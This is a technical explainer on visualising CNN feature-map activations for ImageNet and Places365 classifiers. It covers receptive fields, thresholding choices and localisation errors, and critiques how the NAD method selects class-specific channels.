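# Visualising Feature-Map Activations on ImageNet and Places365 to Test Whether Networks Focus on Object Parts

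## Feature maps, ImageNet, Places365 and the question asked of them

Feature-map visualisation is a group of methods for showing where in an image a neural network responds. The networks are image classifiers, which take a photograph and return a score for every name on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "car factory". To produce these scores, a classifier computes thousands of grids of numbers called feature maps. Each grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so its top left corner corresponds to the top left of the photograph. A researcher can therefore enlarge a grid to the size of the photograph, lay it on top and mark the places with the highest numbers. The result, an activation picture, often has a bright patch on an eye or a wheel, which suggests but does not prove that the network recognises the object by its parts.

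In *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020) published layer-by-layer pictures of this kind for four networks, using goldfish and car factory as the example classes. They made the pictures with their own method, neural architecture disentanglement (NAD), which identifies the part of a network that serves one class.

### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers. Suppose an image is five pixels by five, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and has a white block in the lower right corner. A filter is a smaller grid of weights, here three by three.

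$$
\text{image}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1\end{bmatrix}\quad
\text{filter}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}\quad
\text{feature map}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&1\\0&2&2\\0&3&3\end{bmatrix}
$$

The network places the filter over the nine pixels at the top left, multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the products. All nine pixels are black, so the sum is 0. The network then moves the filter one pixel at a time across and down the image, calculating a new sum at each position. When the filter is in the middle of the bottom row, it has three black pixels under its left column and three white ones under its right column, and the sum is 3. This process is called a convolution, and the nine sums together are the feature map. This filter gives high numbers where the image changes from dark to light from left to right. It would give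 −3 over an edge from light to dark, and most networks then replace negative numbers with zero.

Training sets these weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them over many labelled images so that the correct class gets a higher score. A channel (some authors write "unit" or "filter") is one of the resulting detectors, and it produces one feature map for each image. A layer is a set of channels that all work on the same input. From the second layer on, that input is the stack of feature maps from the previous layer, and each filter spans the whole stack. If the previous layer has 64 channels, a three-by-three filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. A later channel can therefore combine several earlier ones, for instance to detect a corner from a vertical edge and a horizontal edge.

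At its final stage, the network turns the feature maps into class scores, often by averaging each map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. The map above averages 12/9, or 4/3. If the class "goldfish" has weight 3 for this channel and weight −1 for a second channel whose map averages 2, the score is 3 × 4/3 − 2 = 2. The network computes one such sum for every class and converts the sums into probabilities. Because averaging discards position, only the feature maps show where in the photograph the high numbers were.

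Even there, position needs care. The receptive field of a cell in a feature map is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the toy example it is three pixels wide. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, point out that two stacked three-by-three layers have a field of five by five, and three have seven by seven. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general formula for a network whose layers form a single chain:

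$$
r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)
$$

Here $r_0$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels, $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the step size of the filter in layer $i$. Many networks contain pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each two-by-two block and so move in steps of two. Each pooling layer doubles the amount that every later layer adds to the sum.

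For the last convolutional layer of VGG16, one of the four networks in the central case, the formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide in an input 224 pixels wide. The feature maps at that depth have 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers only 16 by 16 pixels when the map is laid over the photograph, yet its value can depend on most of the photograph. A bright patch on a goldfish's eye may be caused by the whole fish or by the water around it. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a pixel's influence falls off roughly as a bell curve from the centre of the field, and that the region with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Position in a feature map is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of what caused the response.

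### Objects in ImageNet, scenes in Places365

Hu and colleagues used two collections of photographs, ImageNet and Places365. ImageNet is a very large image database, but in most work on classifiers the name means the part used for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this part, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidates from image search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the thing named. Each photograph has exactly one label, even if other things are in view, though most photographs have one main subject. Averaged across classes, a picture contains 1.61 examples of the labelled object, and each example fills 35.8% of the area.

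The classes in Places365 are scenes, whereas those in ImageNet are objects. In *Places*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) started from a list of words that could complete the phrase "I am in a place" and collected more than ten million photographs in 434 categories. The standard benchmark keeps 365 of these categories, with 1,803,460 training images (3,068 to 5,000 per class) and 900 test images per class. The paper reports 50 validation images per class, but TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 36,500 validation images in the released files, or 100 per class.

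The same word can mean different things in the two collections. In an earlier version of the Places paper, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) give the example of "elevator", which is an object in ImageNet but an elevator door, interior or lobby in Places, depending on where the photographer stood. When the ImageNet organisers began to ask for the location of each object in 2011, they dropped scene classes such as "New Zealand beach" because no one could sensibly draw a box around the beach.

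"Goldfish" is label 1 in ImageNet and "AutoFactory" is label 28 in Places365. A goldfish has fins, an eye and a tail, and most people would draw the outlines of these parts in about the same place. It is harder to say what the parts of a car factory are, because its half-built cars, robot arms, conveyor and roof are objects with parts of their own. Zhou and colleagues treat a place as made of parts, some of which are objects, just as an object is made of parts such as legs and eyes. Work on trained networks gives this parallel some support. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that the channels that mattered most for the class "ski resort" in a VGG16 trained on Places365 were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

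The parallel still fails in one respect. A network may respond to a goldfish or to the tank around it, but a factory hall is itself the surroundings. If a channel responds to the steel roof, one person may call that a response to part of the factory and another may call it a response to background. Places365 can't settle the matter because it has no labels, boxes or outlines for the objects in a scene. ImageNet has boxes around the labelled object in every validation and test image and in about 40% of the training images, but none around parts such as fins or eyes. Checking a claim about parts therefore requires labels from another source.

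### Four ways of connecting layers

The four networks in the central case are all convolutional, but they differ in what each layer receives from earlier layers. This affects what a feature map at a given depth can be expected to contain. Hu and colleagues used two versions of each network, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365.

VGG16, which Simonyan and Zisserman published in 2014, is the simplest. It has 13 convolutional layers in a single chain, followed by three layers that have no spatial layout, the last of which outputs the class scores. The number of channels grows from 64 in the first layers to 512 in the last, with 4,224 across all the convolutional layers. Each layer receives only the output of the one before, so a picture of one layer shows the only route by which information about the image can reach the class scores.

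Longer chains of this type turned out to be hard to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet and found that the deeper one did worse: its first choice was wrong on 28.54% of validation images, against 27.94% for the shallower one. Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input $x$, and the network then adds the input back, so that the output is

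$$
y = F(x) + x .
$$

With skip connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%. ResNet50 has 50 layers, 48 of them in 16 blocks with skip connections. These connections add a block's input to its output channel by channel, so a bright spot in the result may have been produced by that block or carried through unchanged from an earlier one.

*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu et al., 2016) introduced the design used in DenseNet121, in which each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in the same block, concatenated rather than summed. A block of $L$ layers therefore has $L(L+1)/2$ direct connections, compared with $L$ in a plain chain. Because earlier maps remain available, each layer needs to add only a few new ones, 32 in DenseNet121. The classifier uses 1,024 feature maps, of which only 32 come from the last layer. Visualising the activations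 of those 32 alone would leave out most of the maps that the classifier uses.

DARTS-Net is built from copies of a small module, or cell, and a search algorithm chose how the steps inside the cell connect (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018, *DARTS*). At first, every possible connection carries a weighted mixture of candidate operations, such as convolutions of different sizes, pooling, plain copying, or nothing at all. The algorithm adjusts the weights by gradient descent, the same method that trains the filters, and at the end each step keeps its two strongest inputs. The search ran on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. It took a few days on a graphics processor, while earlier methods had needed 2,000 days or more. Liu and colleagues then used the finished cell on ImageNet. Because no engineer designed the pattern of skips for a purpose, there is no simple expectation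 about what each layer should hold.

These designs date from 2014 to 2019, and the field has since broadened. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, a comparison from September 2026, covers classical and modernised convolutional networks, vision transformers, hybrids of the two, and newer families that replace both convolution and attention with other ways of mixing information across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which allows "flexible long-range interaction" between them (*Can Graphs Help Vision SSMs See Better?*, 2026). In the original form, any patch can affect any other from the first layer on, so the receptive field no longer limits what a cell can depend on. Convolutional networks are still being developed, and *VisionHOPE* (2026) lists several recent ones, which it takes as a sign that local filters remain competitive. Findings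 about feature maps in VGG16 or ResNet50 should carry over fairly directly to these networks, but to transformers only with adjustments.

### Parts, surroundings or something else

When a network gives a photograph a high score for "goldfish", do its channels respond to parts of the fish, to the surroundings, or to something else? Here, "respond", "focus" and "attend" all mean only that a feature map has high values at certain positions. The third possibility is easy to overlook. A channel that responds to any patch of orange will respond to the body of a goldfish and make a convincing picture, but it would also respond to a traffic cone, because it detects a colour rather than a part of the fish or its surroundings.

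Training does not decide between these possibilities. The network is given each photograph's label but not where the goldfish is, so any pattern that correlates with the label can help it predict that label. Suppose that nine in ten goldfish photographs show a glass tank and that tanks are rare in the other classes. A network that had learned to detect tanks would then classify most goldfish photographs correctly. Accuracy on held-out images, the usual check, would not expose the fault, because the ImageNet organisers collected the validation and test images by the same kind of search as the training images, so they would also show tanks. The fault would appear later, when the network was shown a goldfish in a pond or a tank with no fish in it.

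If a network gets the right answer by relying on an accidental pattern in its training photographs, its accuracy will carry over to new photographs only as long as the pattern does. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the ImageNet organisers added the task of locating the object to test whether algorithms learn the look of the object itself "rather than its image context". Hu and colleagues motivate their work with uses in healthcare and criminal justice, where an error of this kind would affect a patient or a defendant.

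Bau and colleagues ask whether a channel that responds to trees does so by coincidence or helps to produce the network's answer. A feature map can have its highest values on a fin even when the class score hardly depends on that channel. To show that a network recognises goldfish by their parts, one therefore has to show that the channel responds to the part, rather than to something else in the same place, and that the score changes when the channel is removed.

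## Turning a feature map into a picture on the image

To show where a layer responds to a photograph, a researcher records the layer's output, combines its channels into one grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, keeps the strongest values and lays them over the photograph. The result might be a bright patch on a goldfish's fin. In their one-sentence description of this process, Hu and colleagues report that they resized the activations and kept the top 5% of activated pixels. This leaves several choices unspecified, some of which can move a patch or create one where the layer hardly responds.

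### Recording the output and combining the channels

The researcher first chooses which part of the network to take feature maps from. For the end of ResNet50, MMPretrain's *cam visualization*, a guide to a toolkit for image classifiers, offers the whole last stage, its third block, or one convolution inside that block. The first two give the same maps because the third block is the last in the stage. The convolution's maps differ because they lack the input that the skip connection adds afterwards. For VGG networks, pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision* suggests the last layer in the part of the network that computes feature maps. In PyTorch's standard VGG16, this is a pooling layer, so its maps have 7 by 7 cells instead of the 14 by 14 of the last convolution.

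The supplement to Hu and colleagues' paper shows 13 layers for VGG16, 17 for ResNet50, 8 for DenseNet121 and 16 for DARTS-Net. The VGG16 count matches its number of convolutional layers, and the ResNet50 count fits its first convolution plus its 16 blocks. DenseNet121 has 120 convolutional layers, so its eight pictures leave out most of them.

A layer with $K$ channels gives $K$ values at each position, and a single picture needs one. Write $A_k(i,j)$ for the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The usual choices are

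$$
M_{\text{mean}}(i,j)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k(i,j),\qquad
M_{\text{sum}}(i,j)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k(i,j),\qquad
M_{\text{max}}(i,j)=\max_k A_k(i,j).
$$

Suppose a layer has three channels, with values 9, 0 and 0 at the fish's eye and 4, 4 and 4 at the gravel below it. The sum is 9 for the eye and 12 for the gravel, so the gravel looks stronger. The eye looks stronger if we take the maximum instead, which is 9 for the eye and 4 for the gravel. The mean is the sum divided by $K$, so it ranks positions in the same order, and a picture of the top 5% is the same with either.

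Hu and colleagues do not state in their paper which rule they used to combine channels. The README for their released code does not give one either, though its commands run the display scripts with a "mask rate" of 0.05, which matches the 5%. The script names begin with "cam", the usual abbreviation for class activation mapping, which weights channels by their importance for a class, but the README does not mention such weights. The missing rule matters for interpretation because a patch on an eye could come from one strong, specialised channel or from dozens of moderate ones.

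### Enlarging the grid

The combined grid has far fewer cells than the photograph has pixels. Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. For a pixel that lies a fraction $a$ of the way from the left cells to the right ones, and a fraction $b$ of the way from the upper cells to the lower ones,

$$
M(p)=(1-a)(1-b)\,M_{00}+a(1-b)\,M_{01}+(1-a)b\,M_{10}+ab\,M_{11}.
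$$

Here the first index of $M$ is 0 for the upper row and 1 for the lower, and the second is 0 for the left column and 1 for the right. The result is 4 halfway between a cell with value 8 and a neighbour with value 0, and 2 in the middle of four cells with values 8, 0, 0 and 0. One bright cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer thus becomes a soft spot 32 pixels across. All 50,176 pixels of the enlarged map are calculated from the 196 numbers in the grid, so the map looks more detailed than it is. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that such smoothing leads non-experts to think the method has estimated a value for every pixel. They were writing about bicubic interpolation, which is closely related to bilinear interpolation.

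Enlargement also places each cell's value at the middle of its own square, which is correct for VGG16. Its four pooling layers move the centre of the receptive field by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 pixels, so the first cell's centre is 8 pixels from the edge, in the middle of a 16-pixel square. ResNet50 shrinks its maps with filters of odd width and padding at the border, which do not move the centre. The receptive field of its first cell is centred on the corner pixel of the photograph, but ordinary enlargement of the last stage's map centres that cell's value 16 pixels from the edges. Every spot in a picture from that stage therefore sits about 15 pixels too far right and down. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), a method for finding what single channels respond to, avoids the shift by anchoring each value at the centre of its receptive field.

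### Keeping the top 5%

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the 5% selected for the picture is about 2,509 pixels. In VGG16's first two layers, where each cell covers one pixel, this is about 2,509 cells. It is about 39 cells in the layers with 28 by 28 cells, and about 10 in the last convolutional layer, where each cell covers 256 pixels. In ResNet50's last stage, which has 7 by 7 cells of 1,024 pixels each, it is between two and three cells. Hu and colleagues reduce the map to two levels, shown and not shown, so the strongest and weakest selected pixels look the same.

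The threshold $\tau$ is whatever value satisfies

$$
\frac{\#\{p: M(p)\ge\tau\}}{50{,}176}=0.05 ,
$$

and the researcher sets it afresh for each image. Suppose a layer's combined map reaches 50 on a photograph of a goldfish. On a photograph of a brick wall it has the same pattern at a hundredth of the strength and reaches only 0.5. The threshold falls by the same factor of 100, and the two pictures highlight exactly the same pixels. The highlight therefore establishes only that the layer responded more strongly there than elsewhere in the same image.

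The fixed quota can also make a layer seem to focus on a part when it responds to the whole object. The average ImageNet object fills over a third of its photograph, so a highlight covering 5% of the photograph can cover at most about a seventh of the object. Even if a layer responded almost evenly to the whole fish, small differences in its response would determine which seventh was highlighted.

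Network Dissection uses a threshold that does not depend on the individual image. For each channel $k$, Bau and colleagues collect its values at every position in every image of a large labelled collection and choose $T_k$ so that

$$
P(a_k>T_k)=0.005 .
$$

In a 14 by 14 map this leaves about one cell per photograph on average, since 196 × 0.005 is 0.98. The advantage of the rule is that the number varies widely between photographs, so one with a weak response gets no highlight and one full of what the channel detects may get a large one. The disadvantages are that the method needs a pass over the whole collection before it can produce the first picture, and that the result depends on what the collection contains. Every channel also exceeds its own threshold somewhere, so the method produces highlights even for a channel with no recognisable meaning. The same approach could be used for a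 combined map like that of Hu and colleagues, with one threshold per layer taken over the whole validation set.

### How much of the photograph a cell can draw on

A better threshold does nothing about position. The receptive-field formula can be worked through as a running total. In VGG16 a three-by-three convolution adds twice the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of its input, and a two-by-two pooling layer adds that distance once and then doubles it. Starting from a single pixel, the total grows like this:

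| Layers of VGG16 | Distance between input cells (pixels) | Added width (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutions 1–2 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 |
| Pooling 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolutions 3–4 | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 14 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Convolutions 5–7 | 4 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 40 |
| Pooling 3 | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| Convolutions 8–10 | 8 | 3 × 16 = 48 | 92 |
| Pooling 4 | 8 | 8 | 100 |
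| Convolutions 11–13 | 16 | 3 × 32 = 96 | 196 |

The last three convolutions add half of the receptive field's final width. Each cell in the resulting feature map can depend on an area 150 times as large as the square it fills in the picture. This area covers 77% of the photograph for the four cells nearest the centre, but only 22% for a corner cell, because most of a corner cell's receptive field lies outside the image. The average over all cells is 47%. Carmichael and colleagues give an average of 52.5% for VGG16 one step later, after the fifth pooling layer. In ResNet50's last stage, the receptive field is over 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole input.

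These are upper limits. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) measured how much of the field matters in practice. They used two copies of an older network with five convolutional layers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on an early version of Places. For each channel, they took the images with the highest activations from a pool of 200,000 and covered a small area of each with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels. Moving the patch three pixels at a time produced about 5,000 altered copies of each image. The drop in the channel's activation at each patch position gave a map of the pixels that mattered. They then centred each map on the image's strongest cell and averaged the maps.

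At the last pooling layer, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide, but the measured field averaged 72 pixels in the Places network and 70 in the ImageNet network, with a standard deviation of about 20 in both. At the first pooling layer, the theoretical field was 19 pixels wide and the measured field about 18. If VGG16 behaves similarly, a spot in its last layer corresponds to an area about 70 pixels wide, which in many goldfish photographs would include the eye, the gill cover and some water. But this estimate comes from different networks and from the images each channel responded to most strongly. A weak response may come from a more spread-out area of the image.

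### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Instead of enlarging the feature map, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced a chosen activation back to the pixels in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They set all other values in the layer to zero and then reversed the layers one at a time. To reverse pooling, they returned each value to the position of its block's maximum, which they had recorded during the normal pass, and filled the rest of the block with zeros. They then replaced negative numbers with zero and applied the layer's filters, flipped horizontally and vertically. The result resembles a small piece of the photograph that emphasises the structures that contributed most to the activation.

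For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus showed the projections of its nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation images, next to the corresponding crops. The crops for one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to grass behind the objects. In an enlarged feature map, the bright spot might well have fallen on whatever stood in front of the grass.

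Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by sliding a grey square over three test images. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, activity in the channel's feature map fell sharply. In one image, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on a car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. Projection corrects errors in locating what a channel responds to, but it doesn't measure how much that channel contributes to the network's prediction.

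### Misplaced boxes in part-prototype networks

The most direct measurements of misplacement come from part-prototype networks. These classifiers store vectors representing pieces of training images and score a new photograph by how closely the cells of its last feature maps match those vectors. To show users the matching piece, the designers of the first such network, ProtoPNet (2019), enlarged the grid of similarities and drew a box around the highest values, much as Hu and colleagues kept the top 5%. Carmichael and colleagues point out that in most such networks every cell can draw on the entire image. A small box on a bird's head suggests a local match, but the match may therefore depend on pixels outside the box.

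In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether pixels outside the box influence the match. They used CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, and drew the smallest box that contained the top 10% of values for the best-matching prototype. An algorithm then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to weaken the match. If the box had marked everything that mattered, the match would have stayed the same. The shift in the table is one minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the old and new boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover.

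| Network | Fall in match strength | Shift of the box | Accuracy before and after | Fall in match strength with remedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% → 68.2% | 1.7% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% → 75.8% | 0.1% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% → 76.0% | 8.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% → 70.4% | 1.7% |

All four networks used ResNet-34 as their base. When Sacha and colleagues rebuilt ProtoPNet on VGG16, match strength fell by 7.0% instead of 23.7%, which they attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. These figures show how much pixels outside the box can affect the match. The usual effect is probably smaller, because the alterations came from an algorithm designed to do damage and would not appear in an ordinary photograph. Even so, a box that looks precise can leave out pixels that the score depends on.

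To reduce this effect during training, Sacha and colleagues pass each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps. They also hide random rectangles in half of the training images. The second pass lengthens training by about 40%. For ProtoPNet, both changes together almost removed the effect without reducing accuracy, and for TesNet the random rectangles alone were enough. ProtoPool improved only slightly.

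Carmichael and colleagues instead compute the exact receptive field of every cell and paint the cell's score over all of it, taking the highest score where fields overlap. They also cut the network off at an earlier layer to keep the painted regions small enough to be parts. To compare this display with ordinary enlargement, they started from a random image and restored the original pixels in the order that each map ranked them. With VGG16 cut after its fifth pooling layer, the match score recovered once 32.0% of the pixels had been restored using their map, against 55.5% using the enlarged map. With an 18-layer ResNet cut after its second stage, the shares were 4.1% and 96.8%, so the enlarged map had ranked the important pixels almost last.

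Cutting the network earlier lowers accuracy. VGG16 classified 79.8% of the birds correctly when cut after the fifth pooling layer, where the mean receptive field is 52.5% of the image, and 76.4% when cut after the fourth, where it is 15.7%. Painting the whole receptive field may also mark too large an area, since measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the outer parts of a field contribute little. In a network already trained, such as the ResNet50 in the central case, painting the whole field at the last stage would colour nearly the entire photograph. This would accurately show which parts of the image can affect a cell, but it would not help a reader tell whether the cell responds to a fin or an eye.

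### Vision transformers

A vision transformer needs one extra step. A common version has one vector for each of 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, plus a vector with no position, the class token, from which it computes the class scores. To make a picture, the researcher drops the class token and arranges the other vectors in a 14 by 14 grid. Each entry of the vectors then serves as a channel, and the top 5% of a channel's cells is again about ten.

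The layer and the rule for combining channels need more careful choice in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. The class scores depend only on the class token after the last block, so the final patch vectors have no effect on them. pytorch-grad-cam therefore reads the output of the normalisation step at the start of that block. This step rescales each patch's vector to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned adjustment. A plain mean or sum over channels would be almost the same at every patch, and the picture would show little apart from the effect of the adjustment. Alternatives are to show single channels, weight the channels by class, or read the values before the normalisation.

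The error in location is also harder to bound for transformers. Carmichael and colleagues list a mean receptive field of 100% for all the transformer-based networks they compare, so their remedy of marking the full field would highlight the whole image. Skip connections carry each patch's content forward, so there is some reason to expect a vector to describe its own patch, but the architecture does not enforce this. Occlusion still works, because it only requires altering the image and recording the resulting change.

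### A current tool

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) is an interactive program for comparing channels across images and classes. It displays a network as a diagram of connected layers, and each layer opens into several views. A scatterplot places images with similar activations close together. A matrix shows how many strongly active channels each pair of images shares. A table has one row per channel and one column per image, and a channel that responds to only one class appears in it as a stripe. The program works with TensorFlow, PyTorch and ONNX models. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded up to 700 images from ten classes into a network with about 350 million parameters and found the program usable but a little slow.

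To fill the table, ChannelExplorer reduces each feature map to one number. By default it adds up the absolute values above an automatically chosen threshold, and users can select the mean, the maximum or the square root of the summed squares instead. Hu and colleagues combine channels and keep positions, whereas this summary keeps channels separate and discards positions. Clicking on an entry in the table brings the positions back as an overlay of that single channel on the photograph. The program scales the feature map, enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, converts it to colours and blends it with the photograph:

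$$
O_c(x,y)=\alpha\,M_c\big(\tilde{C}(x,y)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,f_c(x,y),\qquad \alpha=0.6 .
$$

Here $\tilde{C}$ is the scaled and enlarged feature map, $M_c$ gives the amount of red, green or blue for each value, and $f_c$ is the same colour component of the photograph. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest value that any channel in the layer reaches on any image. Weak responses therefore look weak, unlike in a top 5% picture, but one extreme value in one channel can make every other channel in the layer look faint. The method enlarges the map in the ordinary way, so the positions of spots from deep layers are as uncertain as in the goldfish pictures.

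## Selecting the channels that belong to one class

A feature map depends on the photograph and the network's weights, but not on the class a researcher asks about. If a photograph shows a goldfish next to a mobile phone, each channel produces the same map whether the researcher asks about "goldfish" or "mobile phone". To make a picture for one class, the researcher needs a rule that drops some channels, or weights them differently, before combining them.

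This rule can move the highlighted spot. In the earlier example of a goldfish's eye (9, 0 and 0) and gravel (4, 4 and 4), summing all three channels highlighted the gravel. Keeping only the first channel highlights the eye, by 9 to 4, although the photograph and the network are the same. A class-specific picture is therefore informative about the class only if there is a good reason for the rule used to choose the channels.

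Hu and colleagues' method, NAD, learns a separate class mask for every class in ImageNet and Places365 without changing the network's weights. Each mask is a list with a 1 for every channel to keep and a 0 for every channel to switch off. The part of the network that remains is the sub-architecture for that class.

### The information bottleneck

NAD starts from an idea called the information bottleneck. Mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. For a photograph $x$, its label $y$ and the feature maps $r$ of the last layer, the bottleneck objective is to minimise

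$$
L_{\text{IB}}=\beta\, I(x;r)-I(r;y).
$$

The first term penalises the information $r$ retains about the photograph, the second rewards the information it retains about the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Ideally, the feature maps of a goldfish photograph would record that it shows a goldfish and nothing about the shape of the tank.

Hu and colleagues apply the idea to each pair of neighbouring layers. If $r_i$ stands for the feature maps of layer $i$ and $\tilde r_i$ for the same maps after masking, the objective for that layer is

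$$
L_i=\beta\, I(r_{i-1};\tilde r_i)-I(r_i;\tilde r_i).
$$

They describe this as rewarding information about the chosen class and penalising information about the others. However, the formula contains no label and no reference to other classes. It penalises everything that comes through from the previous layer and rewards everything the layer held before masking. NAD also trains each mask only on photographs of its own class, so it never compares that class with any other.

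Mutual information between large sets of feature maps is too hard to compute directly, so Hu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that assumes bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. They write the masked map as $\tilde r_i=(\mu_i+\varepsilon\sigma_i)\,r_i$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and each channel has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The bound is then

$$
\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(r_i\sigma_i)^2-\log(r_i\sigma_i)^2+(r_i\mu_i)^2-1\Big]+\frac12\Big[\lVert r_i-\mu_i r_i\rVert^2+\log 2\pi+\log(r_i\sigma_i)^2\Big].
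$$

No term contains both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the best $\mu$ doesn't depend on $\sigma$. Hu and colleagues therefore set the noise to zero and keep only the terms with $\mu$, which gives the loss they use for each layer:

$$
L_i=\beta\,(r_i\mu_i)^2+\lVert r_i-\mu_i r_i\rVert^2 .
$$

The first term is small when $\mu$ is near 0, and the second is small when $\mu$ is near 1. Without the noise, the first term penalises the strength of the signal, which is only loosely related to its information content. Multiplying a feature map by 0.2, for example, loses no information, because multiplying it by 5 restores it exactly.

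### Training and cutting the mask

A further term concerns the class itself. It is the cross-entropy between the network's output $\hat y$ and the label:

$$
L_n=-y\log\hat y-(1-y)\log(1-\hat y).
$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class, so the term is small when the network gives "goldfish" a probability near 1 and every other class a probability near 0. The total loss is the sum of this term and the losses of all the layers, averaged over training photographs of the class.

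Each mask starts from random values, which a sigmoid function maps to between 0 and 1. Stochastic gradient descent then adjusts them for 20 iterations at a learning rate of 0.1. Finally, Hu and colleagues set every value above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

An "iteration" here could mean a single update or a full pass through the training images. Before each update, the method rescales a layer's gradient to length 1, so one update moves the layer's whole list of values by a distance of 0.1. Twenty updates would move it by at most 2, which in a layer of 512 channels is about 0.09 per channel, so most of the mask would still be random. However, in the instructions for their released code, Hu and colleagues call the corresponding setting "epoch", which normally means a full pass. Twenty passes would allow many more updates.

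The printed algorithm is also unclear about how the cross-entropy term affects the mask. It computes $\hat y$ from the unmasked feature maps, so changing the mask would not change $\hat y$. The term is meant to make the constrained maps keep the information about the class, which requires passing the masked maps forward. Hu and colleagues did this explicitly in their first version of the method, and the accuracy they report for the sub-architectures would be hard to explain if the unmasked maps were used.

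To choose $\beta$, Hu and colleagues tried ten values for each network and dataset on the first 5% of the classes. They plotted the two parts of the layer loss against each other and took the value at the bend of the curve (the elbow method). The chosen values differ by a factor of more than 200 between VGG16 and ResNet50.

### One channel under the layer loss

The effect of $\beta$ is easiest to see for a single channel with response $r$. The layer loss is $\beta r^2\mu^2+r^2(1-\mu)^2$, and its slope is

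$$
\frac{dL}{d\mu}=2r^2\big[(1+\beta)\mu-1\big],
$$

which is zero at

$$
\mu=\frac{1}{1+\beta}.
$$

The value of $\mu$ that minimises the loss does not depend on the response $r$. If $r$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 4.5, the loss is 450 when the channel is fully kept ($\mu=1$) and 100 when it is dropped ($\mu=0$), with a minimum of about 82 at $\mu=0.18$. If $r$ is 1, every loss is a hundred times smaller, but the minimum is still at $\mu=0.18$. A channel that responds strongly to goldfish therefore gets the same $\mu$ as one that hardly responds to them.

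| Network | β on ImageNet | Best μ | β on Places365 | Best μ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| DARTS-Net | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

According to the published formula, the layer loss alone would, after the cut at 0.5, drop every active channel of VGG16 and keep every active channel of the other three networks, regardless of class. The instructions for the released code also give the value 4.5 for VGG16, but they do not include the loss. If the code scales the two terms differently, the minimum would be elsewhere.

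If the formula is right, the differences between classes must come from somewhere else. They could come from the cross-entropy term, from the interaction between layers (switching off a channel changes the input to every later layer), or from stopping early. Stopping early could matter because the slope is proportional to $r^2$, so the values of strong channels change first, while those of weak channels stay near their random starting points. In VGG16, the layer loss therefore pushes the channels that respond most strongly to goldfish towards zero before the others, and only the cross-entropy term can counteract this.

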